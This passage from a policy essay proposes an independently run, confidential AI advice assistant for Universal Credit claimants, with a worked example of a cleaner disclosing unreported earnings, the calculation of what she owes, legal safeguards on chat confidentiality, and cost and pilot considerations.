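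Claimants can appeal to a tribunal in writing no matter who drafted the letter, but a letter that cites an invented case will damage their credibility. If AI makes appeals much easier to write, agencies will have to hire more staff to answer them, or claimants with good cases will wait longer.

### A proposal for a benefits agency

The following arrangement is a proposal. Parts of it exist in the systems described above, but no agency seems to have combined them. It is designed for Universal Credit:

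1. A public body outside the Department for Work and Pensions runs the assistant. Parliament sets its budget, and the department supplies the guidance.
2. People can use it without logging in. The operator deletes conversations after 30 days, and users can download a signed copy.
3. A statute forbids anyone to use these conversations against the user in a benefits investigation or prosecution. The operator can alert the emergency services if someone's life is at risk or a child is in danger.
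4. Users report changes to the department on a separate form. They see every line before they send it.
5. The operator publishes the prompt and its changes. Welfare advisers run the planted tests, and an ombudsman can restore an earlier version.

Suppose a woman writes, "I've cleaned offices for cash for three months and never told Universal Credit. What happens if I tell them now?"

The chat opened with a notice that the department can't see it. The assistant asks how much she earned and whether she has children or a health condition, because some claimants can earn a certain amount before their benefit falls. She earned £120 a month and has no children or health condition.

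It tells her that she must report the money. At 55p for each pound she earned, the department has overpaid her by about £66 a month, or £198 in total. The department will want this back, and may add a £50 penalty if it thinks she was careless. If it thinks she was dishonest, it could instead prosecute her or offer her a penalty of at least £350. If she didn't report the money for a year, she would owe £792, and a penalty of half that amount would bring the total to £1,188.

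The assistant then offers her a free adviser and the reporting form. It suggests speaking to the adviser first, because the department could use a written admission as evidence. If she opens the form, a new notice warns her that the protection ends there.

If she closes the chat without reporting anything, the operator does nothing. If she asks how to keep the cash out of her bank statements, the assistant refuses and repeats that she has to report it, but still doesn't pass on the conversation.

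Keeping a chat confidential leaves the department no worse off than if the person had never asked, though many taxpayers would object to paying for a service that doesn't report the fraud people disclose to it. Sharing chats with investigators could also recover less money. Suppose a third of the people who ask under this protection go on to report their earnings. Sharing every chat would catch more people only if more than a third of that same group still asked, knowing that investigators would read the chat.

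The barrier would also protect a man who asks about running fifty claims under false names. An exception for serious crime would expose the cleaner too if it were based on the maximum sentence, because fraud in England carries up to ten years in prison whatever the amount. A better exception would let a judge order disclosure when there is evidence of organised fraud above a fixed sum, such as £50,000. Parliament could lower that sum later, so the opening notice would have to state it.

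The arrangement wouldn't have to prevent much fraud or error to pay for itself. If the operator employed 30 people at a full annual cost of £80,000 each, its staff would cost £2.4 million a year, or about £1 for every £4,000 the department overpays. Computing and the extra appeals would add to that.

The department could try the barrier in a few areas before Parliament made it permanent. Participants would need a temporary legal guarantee, since nobody should have to risk prosecution to test the promise. After a year, the department could compare how many people in each area had reported earnings it didn't already know about.
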